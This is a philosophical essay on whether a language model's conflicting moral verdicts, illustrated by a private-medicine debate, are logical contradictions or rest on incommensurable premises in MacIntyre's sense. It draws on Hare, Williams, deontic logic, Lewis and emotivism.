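# Contradiction or Incommensurable Premises: Two Diagnoses of Conflicting Moral Verdicts from Language Models

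## Two ways in which moral verdicts can conflict

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text in reply to a prompt. When people ask them moral questions, a model may call an act permissible in one answer and impermissible in another, even if only the day or the wording has changed. One diagnosis is that the model has contradicted itself by asserting a claim and its denial, so at least one answer is wrong. Another draws on the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1929–2025), who held that many modern moral disputes set one valid argument against another, with no shared standard for choosing between their premises. If his account fits language models, two conflicting answers may contain no error of reasoning.

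A *verdict* here is the moral judgment an answer reaches, such as "permissible" or "impermissible", apart from the reasons for it. *Premises* are the moral and factual claims the verdict is supposed to follow from.

### The debate over private medicine

MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) uses disputes over war, abortion and economic justice to illustrate the problem. *Alasdair MacIntyre's Tradition-Constituted Inquiry*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberalism*, summarises one dispute about economic justice, over private medicine. One side argues that justice demands equal opportunity, which requires equal access to education, health care and other resources. To pay for this, the better-off must give up a good part of their wealth. Any institution that lets one person secure benefits not open to everyone must be abolished, including private medical practices. The other side argues that everyone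 has a right to do as they wish so long as nobody else gets hurt. People may therefore make agreements and exchange services however they choose, and private practices should operate free of regulation, subject only to the market.

Suppose someone asks a model on Monday whether a state may abolish private medicine. The model answers that it may, because everyone should have the same access to a doctor. On Thursday it is asked the same question and answers that the state may not, because doctors and patients are free to contract with each other.

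The equality argument implies that abolition is obligatory, and the liberty argument implies that it is forbidden. These conclusions are not each other's denial, since someone could reject both and hold that abolition is optional. Asking whether abolition is *permissible* gives two answers that do contradict each other. Whatever is obligatory is also permissible, so the equality side answers yes and the liberty side answers no. Let V stand for "it is permissible for the state to abolish private medicine", and not-V for its denial.

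### Validity, consistency and contradiction

An argument is valid when its conclusion cannot be false while all its premises are true. The premises of a valid argument *entail* its conclusion. A valid argument can have false premises. For example, if all doctors are Martians and Smith is a doctor, it follows that Smith is a Martian. A set of claims is consistent when they could all be true together.

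Contradiction means asserting a claim and its denial in the same sense, about the same case, without relativizing either (tying it to a set of assumptions). Monday's and Thursday's answers don't contradict each other if "private medicine" covers all paid treatment in the first and only cosmetic surgery in the second, because the sense has shifted. They also don't contradict each other if Monday's concerns a country with good public hospitals and Thursday's a country with none, because the cases differ.

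The two arguments about private medicine are not yet valid in this strict sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* says that in such disputes each conclusion follows "logically, that is, reasonably" from its premises, which is a looser requirement. To make the arguments strictly valid, we have to add the steps that a speaker would normally leave out. One way to do this is as follows.

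The equality premises, or A:

- The state must eliminate any institution through which some people secure important benefits that are not open to all.
- Private medicine is such an institution.
- Whatever the state must do, it may do.

The liberty premises, or B:

- The state may not forbid agreements that hurt nobody outside them.
- Private medicine consists of such agreements.
- To abolish private medicine is to forbid those agreements.

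A entails V, and B entails not-V. Writing out the premises also shows where the arguments depend on facts. If private clinics draw surgeons away from public wards and public patients wait longer as a result, the agreements hurt outsiders and the second liberty premise is false. Part of the disagreement would then be about hospital staffing, which evidence could settle, or about the meaning of "hurt". MacIntyre's diagnosis applies only to the disagreement that remains once the parties have the facts right and use the words in the same sense.

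### The contrast stated formally

In the clearest case of contradiction, a model uses the same set of premises, P, to reach verdict V in one answer and not-V in a later one. If P is consistent, it cannot entail both verdicts, so at least one of them does not follow from P. An observer can know this without knowing whether P is true.

A pair of verdicts rests on incommensurable premises, in MacIntyre's sense, under these conditions:

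1. A entails V.
2. B entails not-V.
3. A is consistent, and B is consistent.
4. A and B taken together are inconsistent.
5. No accepted standard ranks A against B.

Condition 4 follows from conditions 1 and 2, because the combined premises entail both V and its denial. It is stated separately to make clear that one cannot resolve the conflict by accepting all the premises on both sides. Condition 3 is needed because inconsistent premises entail every conclusion. Such premises can never all be true, so they can never all be true while the conclusion is false. MacIntyre's own examples meet this condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he treats the theories of justice of the American philosophers John Rawls and Robert Nozick as mutually exclusive but internally coherent.

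The first four conditions are easy to satisfy. If A is just the claim V and B is just the claim not-V, all four hold. So for any pair of conflicting verdicts, anyone can come up with premises after the fact that entail them. The diagnosis has content only if the premises give reasons for the verdicts, the answers are based on those premises, and condition 5 holds.

Condition 5 depends on what counts as a shared standard, which is a principle or procedure that ranks rival premises and does not itself presuppose one of them. Candidates are easy to think of and hard to keep neutral. One might prefer the premises that people would choose if they did not know how rich they were going to be. A defender of the liberty premises will object that this treats wealth as if nobody owned it yet. One might instead prefer the premises that best respect what people already own, but that assumes the liberty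 side's view of property. Tossing a coin presupposes neither side, but it only picks a winner, and the loser gets no reason to think the losing premises worse. The missing thing, in a phrase of MacIntyre's that Kenneth McIntyre, in *Practical Reason and Teleology*, quotes, is a "rational way of weighing the claims" of rival premises. (Kenneth McIntyre is a critic of MacIntyre's, with a confusingly similar name.)

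One can claim that no neutral standard exists for comparing rival premises, or only that none exists that all the parties would accept. The encyclopedia's account moves from the first, stronger claim to the second within a sentence. The weaker claim is easier to establish but shows less, because a party can reject a good standard out of stubbornness. Philosophers who think rival premises can be compared argue against the stronger claim.

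Disagreement alone does not satisfy condition 5. On Kenneth McIntyre's reading, people are unable to resolve a dispute only when they start from different presuppositions. Meléndez, in *Macintyre's After Virtue and the Disagreement about Disagreement*, argues that MacIntyre's complaint against the modern world concerns insoluble moral disagreement, not disagreement as such. MacIntyre (2008), replying to critics, likewise emphasizes the "systematic inability" of modern people to resolve their moral disagreements. So if Thursday's answer had also started from the equality premises but had denied that private clinics give anyone an advantage, its conflict with Monday's answer would be an ordinary factual one.

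Meléndez points out that the parties may differ over what counts as rational argument as well as over premises. The five conditions leave this out and assume one notion of entailment for everybody, which is safe enough for three-line deductions like those above. Longer moral arguments depend on analogy, precedent and the weighing of considerations, and the two sides may disagree about whether a given step is a good one. When they do, they are further apart than the five conditions indicate.

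### Flat verdicts and conditional ones

"Abolition is permissible" and "abolition is impermissible" contradict each other when stated without qualification. "Given the equality premises, abolition is permissible" and "given the liberty premises, abolition is impermissible" do not. If A is the equality premises, B the liberty premises, and V the verdict that abolition is permissible, these statements have the form "if A, then V" and "if B, then not-V". Because A entails V and B entails not-V, both conditionals are logical truths, whatever anyone thinks about medicine, and so cannot contradict each other. A person who accepts both is committed to only one claim about the premises, that those in A and B are not all true.

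The prefix has a price. The user wanted to know whether the state may abolish private medicine, and neither conditional tells them.

The word "given" can also mislead, because it can mean "if" or "since". Most readers would take "Given that everyone deserves equal access to a doctor, the state may abolish private practice" to assert that everyone does deserve equal access. Read that way, the sentence gives a reason for the verdict without making the verdict conditional on it. It therefore commits the model to A, and so to V, and a matching sentence built on the liberty premises brings the contradiction back.

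So one pair of answers can fit both diagnoses. If a model reasons from A on Monday and from B on Thursday, and states each verdict without qualification, it has contradicted itself by the definition above, even if both arguments are valid. The diagnoses then differ on where the conflict comes from and what would fix it.

Value theorists also use "incommensurable" in a different sense, for two *options* when neither is better and they are not equally good. The usual evidence is that slightly improving one option still doesn't make it the better of the two. When *premises* are incommensurable, each set can still yield a clear ranking of the options. The equality premises imply that abolition is better than private practice and the liberty premises imply the reverse, but nobody can rank the premises themselves.

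### How a model comes to give varying answers

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. A verdict such as "permissible" is one or more tokens, and four features of the process allow it to vary.

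The model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of writing by many authors, from philosophy journals to online forums. These authors disagree, with some arguing from equal access and others from freedom of contract. To predict well, the model must be able to continue either argument, and the prediction task does not reward it for reconciling them.

Developers then train the model further on feedback. People or other models compare or score candidate answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. This can narrow the range of verdicts a good deal. But the people giving feedback hold different moral premises, and someone who judges answers one at a time may find both the Monday and Thursday answers well argued. Unless the developer compares verdicts across answers, the conflict can go unnoticed.

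Sampling, the random draw of each token, adds variation even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose a model answers "permissible" 60 per cent of the time and "impermissible" 40 per cent. Two independent answers to the same question will then conflict with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48 per cent. A model's *noise floor* is how often its verdict changes when someone asks the same question again. Developers can lower it by having the software always choose the most probable token, but that doesn't reduce the effect of wording.

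The wording matters because every probability depends on all the preceding text, including the user's question, the earlier conversation and any instructions from the company running the chatbot. The likely continuations change if the user begins with a doctor opening a clinic instead of a story about waiting lists.

Sampling and wording can produce either kind of conflict. If the model writes its reasons first, an early random draw may introduce a sentence about equal access. Every later token then depends on that sentence, and the rest of the answer may follow validly from the equality premises. Another draw would have led the model to the liberty premises. But the model may also give its verdict first and then generate reasons to fit whichever verdict was sampled. The two processes can produce identical text, so a changed verdict, even with a respectable argument, does not by itself show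 which diagnosis is right.

### Correction, disclosure and choice

In a contradiction, the model used the same premises on both days, so one of its answers does not follow from them. The developer should find the faulty step and train the model not to make it, and users lose nothing when the model stops giving the faulty answer.

That remedy has a different result when the premises are incommensurable. A developer who trains the model to answer "permissible" every time has chosen the equality premises for every user, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice to make. The answers would be uniform, but a user who starts from freedom of contract would see a settled verdict with no sign that it depends on a premise they reject. When premises conflict in this way, the model should instead disclose what its verdict depends on and what the rival premises would imply, or the developer or user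 should choose openly between the premises.

Mistaking an error for a clash of premises also does harm, because it excuses the error. The excuse is always available, since anyone can find premises to fit a verdict after the fact. A hospital ethics committee that consulted the model on both days would then attribute two well-written but conflicting answers to moral diversity, when one of them was a mistake.

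## The view that conflicting verdicts are contradictions

The British philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) held that moral judgments prescribe conduct, as orders do, but also invoke universal principles that apply to all similar cases (Price, *Hare, Richard Mervyn (1919–2002)*, 2018). Orders carry no such commitment, so a sergeant who orders a platoon to turn left on Monday and right on Thursday has not contradicted himself. This feature of moral judgments is called *universalizability*. LeMasters, in *Hare on Universalizability*, connects it with the rules that give words their descriptive meaning. Anyone who calls one thing red must be willing to call red whatever resembles it in the relevant respect, and on Hare's view "permissible" works the same way.

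Applied to the two answers about private medicine, the argument runs as follows.

1. On Monday the model asserts that a certain state may abolish private medicine.
2. By universalizability, the model must accept that any state in relevantly similar circumstances may do so.
3. Thursday's question concerns a state in relevantly similar circumstances.
4. So Monday's answer commits the model to "permissible" on Thursday.
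5. On Thursday the model answers "impermissible".

If both questions concern the same state, steps 2 and 3 are unnecessary, because the two answers are already a claim and its denial. Universalizability matters when the user swaps Ireland for Portugal, or surgeons for dentists. The argument then depends on which differences are relevant, and Hare's requirement doesn't settle that. It also doesn't identify the mistaken verdict, since the model could satisfy it by withdrawing either one.

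A person who gives conflicting verdicts can sometimes explain that they changed their mind after reading or hearing something in between. This explanation usually doesn't apply to a model because, unless the developer has updated it, the same trained network produced both answers and learned nothing between them.

People also tend to want a verdict because somebody has to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a moral theory guides action properly when it sorts an agent's options into forbidden, merely permissible and obligatory ones. It can fail by recommending incompatible actions or by recommending none. A health minister who consulted the model twice could leave the clinics open, which is consistent with both verdicts considered apart from their reasons. But Monday's reasons imply that the state *must* close them, so leaving them open amounts to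 siding with Thursday's verdict.

The last part of the case concerns what the model wrote. Someone defending the model may say that Monday's verdict meant "permissible, given the equality premises", but if the answer contained no such condition, the interpreter has added it.

It is less clear how often models leave the condition out. *Incoherent by Design* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026), which looks for logical conflicts among a model's answers, works through six sample answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. One calls a decision to fund small library branches morally correct, with no conditions. Four end by making the matter depend on something, such as motives, consequences or the particular circumstances. Only one of those four, about an employee who has repeatedly broken company rules, comes close to naming rival premises. According to that answer, leniency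 could be right if the company values compassion, and dismissal may be the only right option if it values strict adherence to policy. Six answers from one small model are too few to establish a general rate, but they show that an observer has to check each answer for conditions. "It depends on the circumstances" makes a verdict conditional on facts, not on moral premises, and a model that gives this reply twice has not reached a verdict that it could contradict.

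### Contradictions and dilemmas

Calling the same act "permissible" and "not permissible" in the same sense is a contradiction. Other conflicting answers contradict each other only when combined with additional principles.

The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described a student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to go and fight, but he lived with his mother and was her one consolation. If a model says one day that he ought to stay and another day that he ought to go, neither answer asserts the denial of "he ought to stay", which is "it is not the case that he ought to stay". Even "he ought to go" and "he ought not to go" are not strictly each other's denial, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Logicians write O*p* for "the agent ought to do *p*", and the contradictory of O*p* is not-O*p*, which differs from O(not-*p*).

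Together, the two answers describe a *moral dilemma*, in which the agent ought to do each of two acts and can do each, but cannot do both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Two further principles turn this into a contradiction. *Ought implies can* means that if someone ought to do a thing, they can do it. *Agglomeration* means that if someone ought to do each of two things, they ought to do both. Let *p* be staying, *q* be going, and C mean "the student can".

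1. O*p*
2. O*q*
3. not-C(*p* and *q*)
4. O(*p* and *q*), from 1 and 2 by agglomeration
5. C(*p* and *q*), from 4 because ought implies can

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other.

A second derivation needs neither principle. It assumes that if doing one act brings about another, an obligation to do the first carries over to the second. The student ought to stay, and staying brings it about that he does not go, so he ought not to go. But he also ought to go. The derivation also assumes that whatever is obligatory is permissible, and that an act is permissible exactly when the agent has no obligation to refrain from it. Going is then both permissible and not permissible, which is a contradiction without any further derivation. According to the encyclopedia, these principles have a better claim to be conceptual truths than those in the first derivation, although philosophers have argued more about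 the first derivation.

The dispute over private medicine has the same structure, but its equality premises already include the step from "obligatory" to "permissible", so the verdicts contradict each other without an additional premise.

### Accepting a dilemma without a contradiction

In "Ethical Consistency", an essay in *Problems of the Self*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams defends moral dilemmas by comparing moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. A man might believe that a certain person became a minister in October 1964 and that this person was a Conservative. The beliefs are consistent, but once he learns that no Conservative became a minister then, he will hold at least one of them less firmly. Finding that two desires conflict does not weaken either in this way. Williams thinks that conflicting "oughts" are more like desires in this respect.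 Someone who has acted for the best may still regret the claim they neglected and try to make it up to the people affected. Williams writes that Agamemnon, the Greek commander who killed his daughter for the sake of the expedition to Troy, lies awake because of a certainty, not a doubt. If choosing one "ought" had shown the other to be false, it would be hard to explain what he has to regret.

Williams therefore keeps both "oughts" and rejects agglomeration, so line 4 of the first derivation no longer follows. Similarly, two houses may each be a sensible purchase even though buying both would be ruinous.

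Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, accepts Williams's picture of moral conflict but finds this remedy too crude, because people routinely combine obligations when they reason. A doctor who ought to record a dose and ought to tell the nurse about it ought to do both. Beirlaen instead makes agglomeration conditional on "ought implies can", so obligations that the agent cannot fulfil together stay separate.

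The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had earlier proposed the same kind of restriction. Under his rule of Consistent Aggregation, which van der Torre and Tan set out, two obligations combine only if their contents are logically consistent with each other. For Sartre's student, the test of consistency also has to include the facts, since logic alone does not rule out a person being in two places at once.

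This restriction is not enough by itself. Van der Torre and Tan discuss a difficulty known as van Fraassen's paradox, which the student's case can illustrate. Suppose he ought to go and ought not to go. If he ought to go, then by a principle called weakening he ought to go or steal, because going is one way of doing that. "Go or steal" is consistent with "don't go", so the restricted rule combines them into an obligation to do both, which he can meet only by stealing. The same argument works for any other act. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus call this step from one conflict to every obligation whatever *deontic explosion*. A logic that allows moral conflicts has to block it, so a defender of dilemmas must limit weakening too.

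The second derivation also infers an obligation to do one act from an obligation to do another. Many defenders of dilemmas reject that step, for a reason that does not depend on dilemmas. Helping a traveller whom robbers have attacked implies that robbers have attacked him, but it hardly follows that if someone ought to help him, the robbery ought to have happened. Philosophers call this the Good Samaritan paradox.

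The American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus, in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), asks when the principles themselves are consistent. By her definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, rules are consistent when we can conceive of a world where nobody ever has to break one of them to keep another. The equality and liberty rules pass. In a country where every important benefit was already open to everyone, the state could obey the equality rule without forbidding a single harmless agreement. The two rules clash only because of what private clinics are like in countries such as ours. (The full premise sets, which include claims about private clinics, are still jointly inconsistent.)

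Passing Marcus's test doesn't help anyone decide what to do when duties conflict. The encyclopedia's example is a defence lawyer who must keep a client's confidences and also be candid with the court. The lawyer could easily fulfil both duties if clients never lied under oath, but a lawyer whose client has just lied must still choose between them.

None of these defences makes the Monday and Thursday answers consistent as they stand. Williams and van Fraassen allow someone to hold consistently that there is a real requirement on each side. If a model gives that verdict in both answers, it has described a dilemma and may be right. But "impermissible" asserts a prohibition that "permissible" denies. These verdicts conflict even if obligations are never combined, so restricting how obligations combine will not remove the conflict.

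### One speaker with both sets of premises

The defender's main reply is that each verdict holds only relative to its premises. This is easy to accept in the debate MacIntyre describes, where one party accepts the equality premises (A), the other accepts the liberty premises (B), and neither has to answer for both. A model that argues from A on Monday and from B on Thursday speaks for both parties. It does not contradict itself if it only reports what each set implies, as a lecturer does when describing two theories. But if it accepts both sets, it accepts inconsistent premises.

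In classical logic, the standard system, such a body of premises entails every claim, and the derivation is short. Let V again be the verdict that abolition is permissible, and let W be any claim, such as "the state may imprison people for falling ill".

1. V, which follows from A
2. not-V, which follows from B
3. V or W, from 1, since an "or" statement is true if either part is
4. W, from 2 and 3, since ruling out V leaves only W

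Logicians call this result *explosion*. One could adopt a logic in which it fails, but that is hard to reconcile with MacIntyre's view that rival parties all defer to logic. In practice, no model starts recommending prison for the sick because it has argued both sides of a question about clinics. Something must keep the two sets of premises from combining, and two well-known accounts describe how this could work.

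Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed in 1970 reasoning from *maximal consistent subsets*, which are consistent sets of premises that would become inconsistent if any other premise from the list were added. A and B contain three premises each, and dropping any one of the six restores consistency, so there are six maximal consistent subsets of five premises each. Three of them keep all of A and entail V, and the other three keep all of B and entail not-V.

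A strict reasoner accepts only what follows from every subset. This reasoner rejects both verdicts but accepts any premise that plays no part in the conflict, such as "doctors need training", because every subset contains it. A lenient reasoner accepts whatever follows from at least one subset. This reasoner accepts V and also accepts not-V, but does not accept their conjunction, because no single subset entails both. Neither reasoner accepts the claim about prison.

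The method limits the effects of the contradiction without deciding between the premises. Counting subsets as votes would be a mistake, because the count depends on how the premises are written. If the three equality premises are joined with "and" into one sentence, there are four maximal consistent subsets, and three of them entail V.

The American philosopher David Lewis gives the second account in *Logic for Equivocators*. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street, in Princeton, ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true. Yet he did not believe everything, and he did not believe the conjunction of the three. He explains this by saying that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, each consistent, and that different fragments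 were active in different situations, never all at once. The belief about the street was in one fragment and the belief about the railway in another, while the belief that they were parallel was in both.

Lewis was inclined to think that classical logic applies without restriction within a fragment. Trouble comes only from combining premises from fragments that disagree, so the remedy is not to combine them. Someone can therefore believe one thing and believe another without believing both together. In a postscript to *Truth in Fiction*, Lewis considers inconsistent stories, where the same danger arises because a reader who treated such a story as a single body of claims would have to count everything as true in it.

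Lewis's account is more natural for a language model than Rescher and Manor's, because his fragments depend on how a mind stores its beliefs and what calls them up, while their subsets depend only on the list of premises. A prompt about waiting lists may call up the equality premises, and a prompt about a doctor opening a clinic may call up the liberty premises. Lewis's account fits less well when the identical prompt produces both verdicts, because the fragment in use would then have to depend on the random draw of tokens.

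### Is a fragmented speaker inconsistent?

Lewis's own description suggests that beliefs held in separate fragments can still contradict each other. He calls himself the repository of a "mildly inconsistent corpus" and identifies its inconsistencies with the disagreements between fragments. At least one of his beliefs about Princeton was false, and keeping them apart did not correct it. Similarly, if a model asserts V in one conversation and not-V in another, one of those assertions is false, and a user who believes both has contradictory beliefs, whatever kept the two apart inside the model.

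There is also a case for saying no, because neither fragment contains a contradiction, each verdict follows from the premises in use at the time, and the speaker never accepts "V and not-V". Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, argues that some kinds of inconsistency can be rational, and that drawing on an inconsistent set of beliefs is generally better than forcing the whole system to be consistent. People who had to reconcile all their moral convictions before answering a question about clinics would never answer it. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, recommends fragmentation as an explanation of how people can have information available for some purposes and not for others, but lists how to evaluate the rationality of fragmented believers as an unsolved problem.

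A fragmented speaker seems to contradict itself in what it asserts, but not in how it reasons. Even when a fragmented model has contradicted itself, it doesn't follow that it should resolve the conflict as Lewis did. When Lewis brought his separate beliefs together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest, and a map could have confirmed it. Bringing the equality and liberty premises together would show that they cannot all be true, but not which of them to give up.

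## The view that the verdicts rest on incommensurable premises

MacIntyre (2007) argues in *After Virtue* that people in a modern moral dispute have nothing like the map Lewis could have used to check his beliefs about Princeton. The book's second chapter discusses debates over war, abortion and private medicine, of a kind MacIntyre thinks anyone might hear in a bar or read in a newspaper editorial. He writes that these debates never end because our culture seems to have no rational way of securing moral agreement.

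### The debates over war and abortion

Three parties argue about war. With a few unstated steps added, their arguments run as follows.

The pacifist:

1. In a just war, the good to be achieved outweighs the evils, and the armies can clearly tell combatants from innocent noncombatants.
2. In a modern war, nobody can reliably calculate how far the fighting will escalate, and nobody can draw that distinction in practice.
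3. So no modern war can be just, and we all ought to be pacifists.

The advocate of deterrence:

1. We ought to do whatever peace requires.
2. Peace requires deterring potential aggressors.
3. A country can deter them only if it arms itself and is prepared to fight limited wars and to go beyond the nuclear brink.
4. So a country ought to arm itself and be prepared to do these things.

The supporter of liberation:

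1. Whatever is necessary to destroy the exploitative domination that stands between mankind and happiness is justified.
2. Wars to liberate oppressed groups are necessary for this.
3. So those wars are justified.

MacIntyre finds that the pacifist's appeal to justice and innocence conflicts with the deterrence advocate's appeal to success and survival. Both arguments also depend on facts. If precise weapons allowed armies to spare civilians, the pacifist would have to rely on the danger of escalation alone. A country that had stayed at peace for a century without an army would be evidence against the claim that peace requires deterrence.

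The debate over abortion also has three parties.

The defender of rights:

1. Everybody has certain rights over their own body.
2. While the embryo is essentially part of the mother's body, those rights cover the decision whether to have an abortion.
3. So abortion is permissible, and the law ought to allow it.

The follower of the Golden Rule:

1. I cannot will that my own mother had ended her pregnancy with me, unless perhaps the embryo was certainly dead or badly damaged.
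2. If I cannot will this in my own case, I cannot consistently deny to others the right to life that I claim for myself.
3. So I must deny that a mother has a general right to an abortion.

The opponent who calls abortion murder:

1. Murder is the taking of innocent life, and it is wrong.
2. An embryo is an identifiable individual that differs from a newborn only in being at an earlier stage, and it is innocent if anyone is.
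3. So abortion is murder, and the law ought to prohibit it.

The follower of the Golden Rule takes no position on the law. The other two disagree about what an embryo is before they reach any moral question, since one treats it as part of the mother's body and the other as a separate individual. Someone could accept both moral principles, that people have rights over their own bodies and that nobody may kill the innocent, and still have to decide which description is right. So these two don't disagree purely over moral premises.

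MacIntyre identifies the clash in the abortion debate as one between rights and universalizability. This matters because the case made on Hare's behalf used universalizability to show that two verdicts conflict. Here, one party relies on that principle and another is unmoved by it. The defender of rights can easily universalize by holding that every woman, including the speaker's own mother, may decide for herself. Hare's requirement that like cases get like verdicts may be neutral, but the Golden Rule argument goes further by making what someone can will about their own birth decide what other people may do.

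### What the debates have in common

MacIntyre says the arguments in each debate are valid or easy to make valid, but their premises use quite different concepts and so make claims of different kinds. He calls this conceptual incommensurability, adapting a term from the philosophy of science. Each party can argue back from its conclusion to its premises, but argument stops there, and the parties then assert their premises against each other. He thinks this may explain why so much moral debate sounds shrill.

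Olszynka (2016), in *Some Problems of Alasdair MacIntyre's 'Emotivism Thesis'*, finds an ambiguity in MacIntyre's argument. MacIntyre sometimes implies that we have no way of weighing the premises because their concepts are so different, and sometimes that we call the concepts incommensurable because we have no way of weighing them. The difference between the concepts isn't enough to support the argument because, as Olszynka points out, rights, needs, utility and justice could each have a different role within one coherent theory. The argument therefore depends on the claim that our society has no procedure for deciding between them, which is the fifth condition for incommensurable premises given earlier.

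The parties nonetheless talk as though an impersonal standard existed. MacIntyre compares two replies to someone who asks why they should do as they are told. "Because I wish it" gives them a reason only if they have cause to care about the speaker's wishes, as a soldier does with a superior officer. "Because it is your duty" is meant to give a reason that is good or bad no matter who says it. People in moral debates talk in the second way, and so does the model in its Monday and Thursday answers about private medicine. Neither answer presents its verdict as a preference of the model or its developer.

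The premises also come from different periods and places. MacIntyre traces the pacifist's idea of justice to Aristotle, the case for deterrence to Machiavelli, and liberation to Marx and, further back, Fichte. He traces rights over one's body to Locke and universalizability to Kant. He explains the deadlock by arguing that these concepts are remnants of larger traditions whose other parts have disappeared.

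Olszynka doubts that explanation. Thomas Aquinas combined sources from very different cultures into a coherent whole, so varied origins need not produce deadlock. And if the old concepts have lost most of their content, it is unclear why differences in that content would still prevent us from comparing them. These are serious objections to the historical explanation, but the diagnosis of conflicting verdicts doesn't depend on it, because two premises may lack a common standard wherever they came from.

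### From public disagreement to private arbitrariness

So far the account concerns opponents, each with their own premises, and a model that answers both ways has no opponent. MacIntyre extends the account to arguments that people have within themselves:

1. Someone who argues for a position in public has presumably already settled the matter in their own mind.
2. They have no criteria or reasons that would compel an opponent to agree.
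3. So they can have appealed to no such criteria or reasons in making up their own mind.
4. So their position seems to rest on a non-rational decision.

The step from 2 to 3 works for the choice of premises, but not for the verdicts drawn from them. Someone who thinks the state may abolish private medicine has a good reason for that verdict, namely the equality premises, but has no reason for preferring those premises to the liberty ones. Because they speak in the impersonal idiom, they can't just reply that the equality premises are right for them. A reason that holds whoever utters it would also be a reason for the opponent, so if they have none to give the opponent, they have none at all. The step can look too quick, because an astronomer can have excellent reasons for thinking the earth is round and still fail to convince a member of a flat-earth society. But MacIntyre is concerned with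 what the speaker has to offer, however the listener takes it. Even for the choice of premises, he claims only "the appearance" of arbitrariness.

This step lets the diagnosis apply to a single speaker. Someone deliberating alone about private clinics can trace either argument back to its premises and find nothing further to appeal to. If they settle on equality one day and liberty another, they may have reasoned equally well both times. A model could do the same, and the "decision" behind its premises might be just the random draw of an early token. The two verdicts would still conflict, even if neither rested on a faulty inference.

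### Emotivism and the use of moral language

If nobody can find the missing reason, perhaps there never was one, as *emotivism* holds. MacIntyre, quoted in *Virtues and Practices in the Christian Tradition* (Murphy, Kallenberg and Nation, 2003), defines emotivism as the view that moral judgments are "nothing but expressions of preference, expressions of attitude or feeling". For the American philosopher Charles Stevenson, "this is good" means something like "I approve of this; do so as well".

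Mahon, in *MacIntyre and the Emotivists*, recounts Stevenson's example of a public dole, a payment to the unemployed. Two people agree on every consequence the dole would have, yet one calls it good and the other bad, because one is sympathetic and the other cold. Stevenson thinks no rational method will settle the matter, but that the sympathetic person may still win the other over by describing the sufferings of the poor movingly enough.

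On this theory, the model's two answers about private medicine would express opposed attitudes without asserting a claim and its denial. The answers would therefore not contradict each other in the sense defined here, and we would not need to talk about incommensurable premises.

MacIntyre rejects emotivism as a theory of what moral sentences mean. He borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which an angry schoolmaster shouts "Seven times seven equals forty-nine!" at a boy who has got a sum wrong. The schoolmaster is venting his feelings, but the sentence is about arithmetic. People may use a sentence to express a feeling on a particular occasion, but its meaning stays the same from one occasion to the next. MacIntyre also objects that Stevenson attends to how people try to influence one another but says little about how they first form the moral views to which they try to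 convert others.

MacIntyre does think, though, that emotivism comes close to describing how some people came to *use* moral language. Stevenson had studied at Cambridge, where the philosopher G. E. Moore taught that people simply perceive goodness. According to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who belonged to Moore's circle, whoever spoke with the greatest appearance of conviction won the arguments there. MacIntyre thinks the disputants, who believed they were detecting goodness, were pressing their preferences on one another, and that the objective meaning of their words hid this even from themselves. He thinks much of modern society now argues in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* reports that he calls this a "culture of emotivism".

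This is a narrower claim than emotivism. *The Problems with Emotivism* (2000) defends MacIntyre's view that emotivism is false both as an account of the meaning of moral language and as an account of its function. Emotivism can be wrong about moral language in general and still describe its use in Cambridge after 1903 quite well.

In his chapter of the book with Murphy and Nation, Kallenberg adds that emotivism doesn't explain the pattern of the debates. If one person merely disapproves of abortion and another doesn't, it is odd that one talks about the wrongness of killing and the other about natural rights, and odder that both expect the argument to have a winner.

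Olszynka argues that if moral arguments rarely move opponents, it seems wrong to describe them as tools for influencing people. MacIntyre partly answers this in a passage Olszynka quotes, where he observes that protesters mostly address people who already share their premises. Such speeches can strengthen a feeling without changing anyone's mind. This answer fits rallies better than it fits the talk-show debates he starts from.

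The model's answers still conflict under MacIntyre's diagnosis, because he keeps the objective meaning of moral words. To call an act "impermissible" is still to make a claim meant to hold for everybody.

### Shared logic without a shared standard

MacIntyre thinks philosophers were mistaken to suppose that moral premises must be arbitrary, according to the New York Review of Books's review of *After Virtue*. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?*, MacIntyre (1988) develops the alternative. He argues that every form of rationality belongs to some *tradition*, a historically extended practice of argument with its own standards of good reasoning. His main representatives of rival traditions are Aristotle, Augustine, Aquinas and Hume.

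MacIntyre argues that members of such traditions can disagree with one another because they all give some authority to logic. If they did not, they could not recognise their claims as incompatible. But what they share is not enough to settle the dispute.

Private medicine shows how thin it is. A stands for the equality premises, B for the liberty premises, and V for the verdict that abolition is permissible. Both sides can agree that A entails V and that B entails not-V, and so that A and B cannot both be true. Each can then continue:

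- The equality side: A is true, so V is true, so at least one premise in B is false.
- The liberty side: B is true, so V is false, so at least one premise in A is false.

Both arguments are valid, and each turns the other side's reasoning into a refutation of its premises. Logic alone favours neither.

MacIntyre sees the same thing among modern moral philosophers. Rawls, Nozick and others broadly share a conception of rationality but still disagree about morality, and *Alasdair MacIntyre's Tradition-Constituted Inquiry* reports that he takes this as strong evidence against building morality on reason alone. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, because people who share an adequate standard also disagree when some of them misapply it.

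### How a tradition can be defeated

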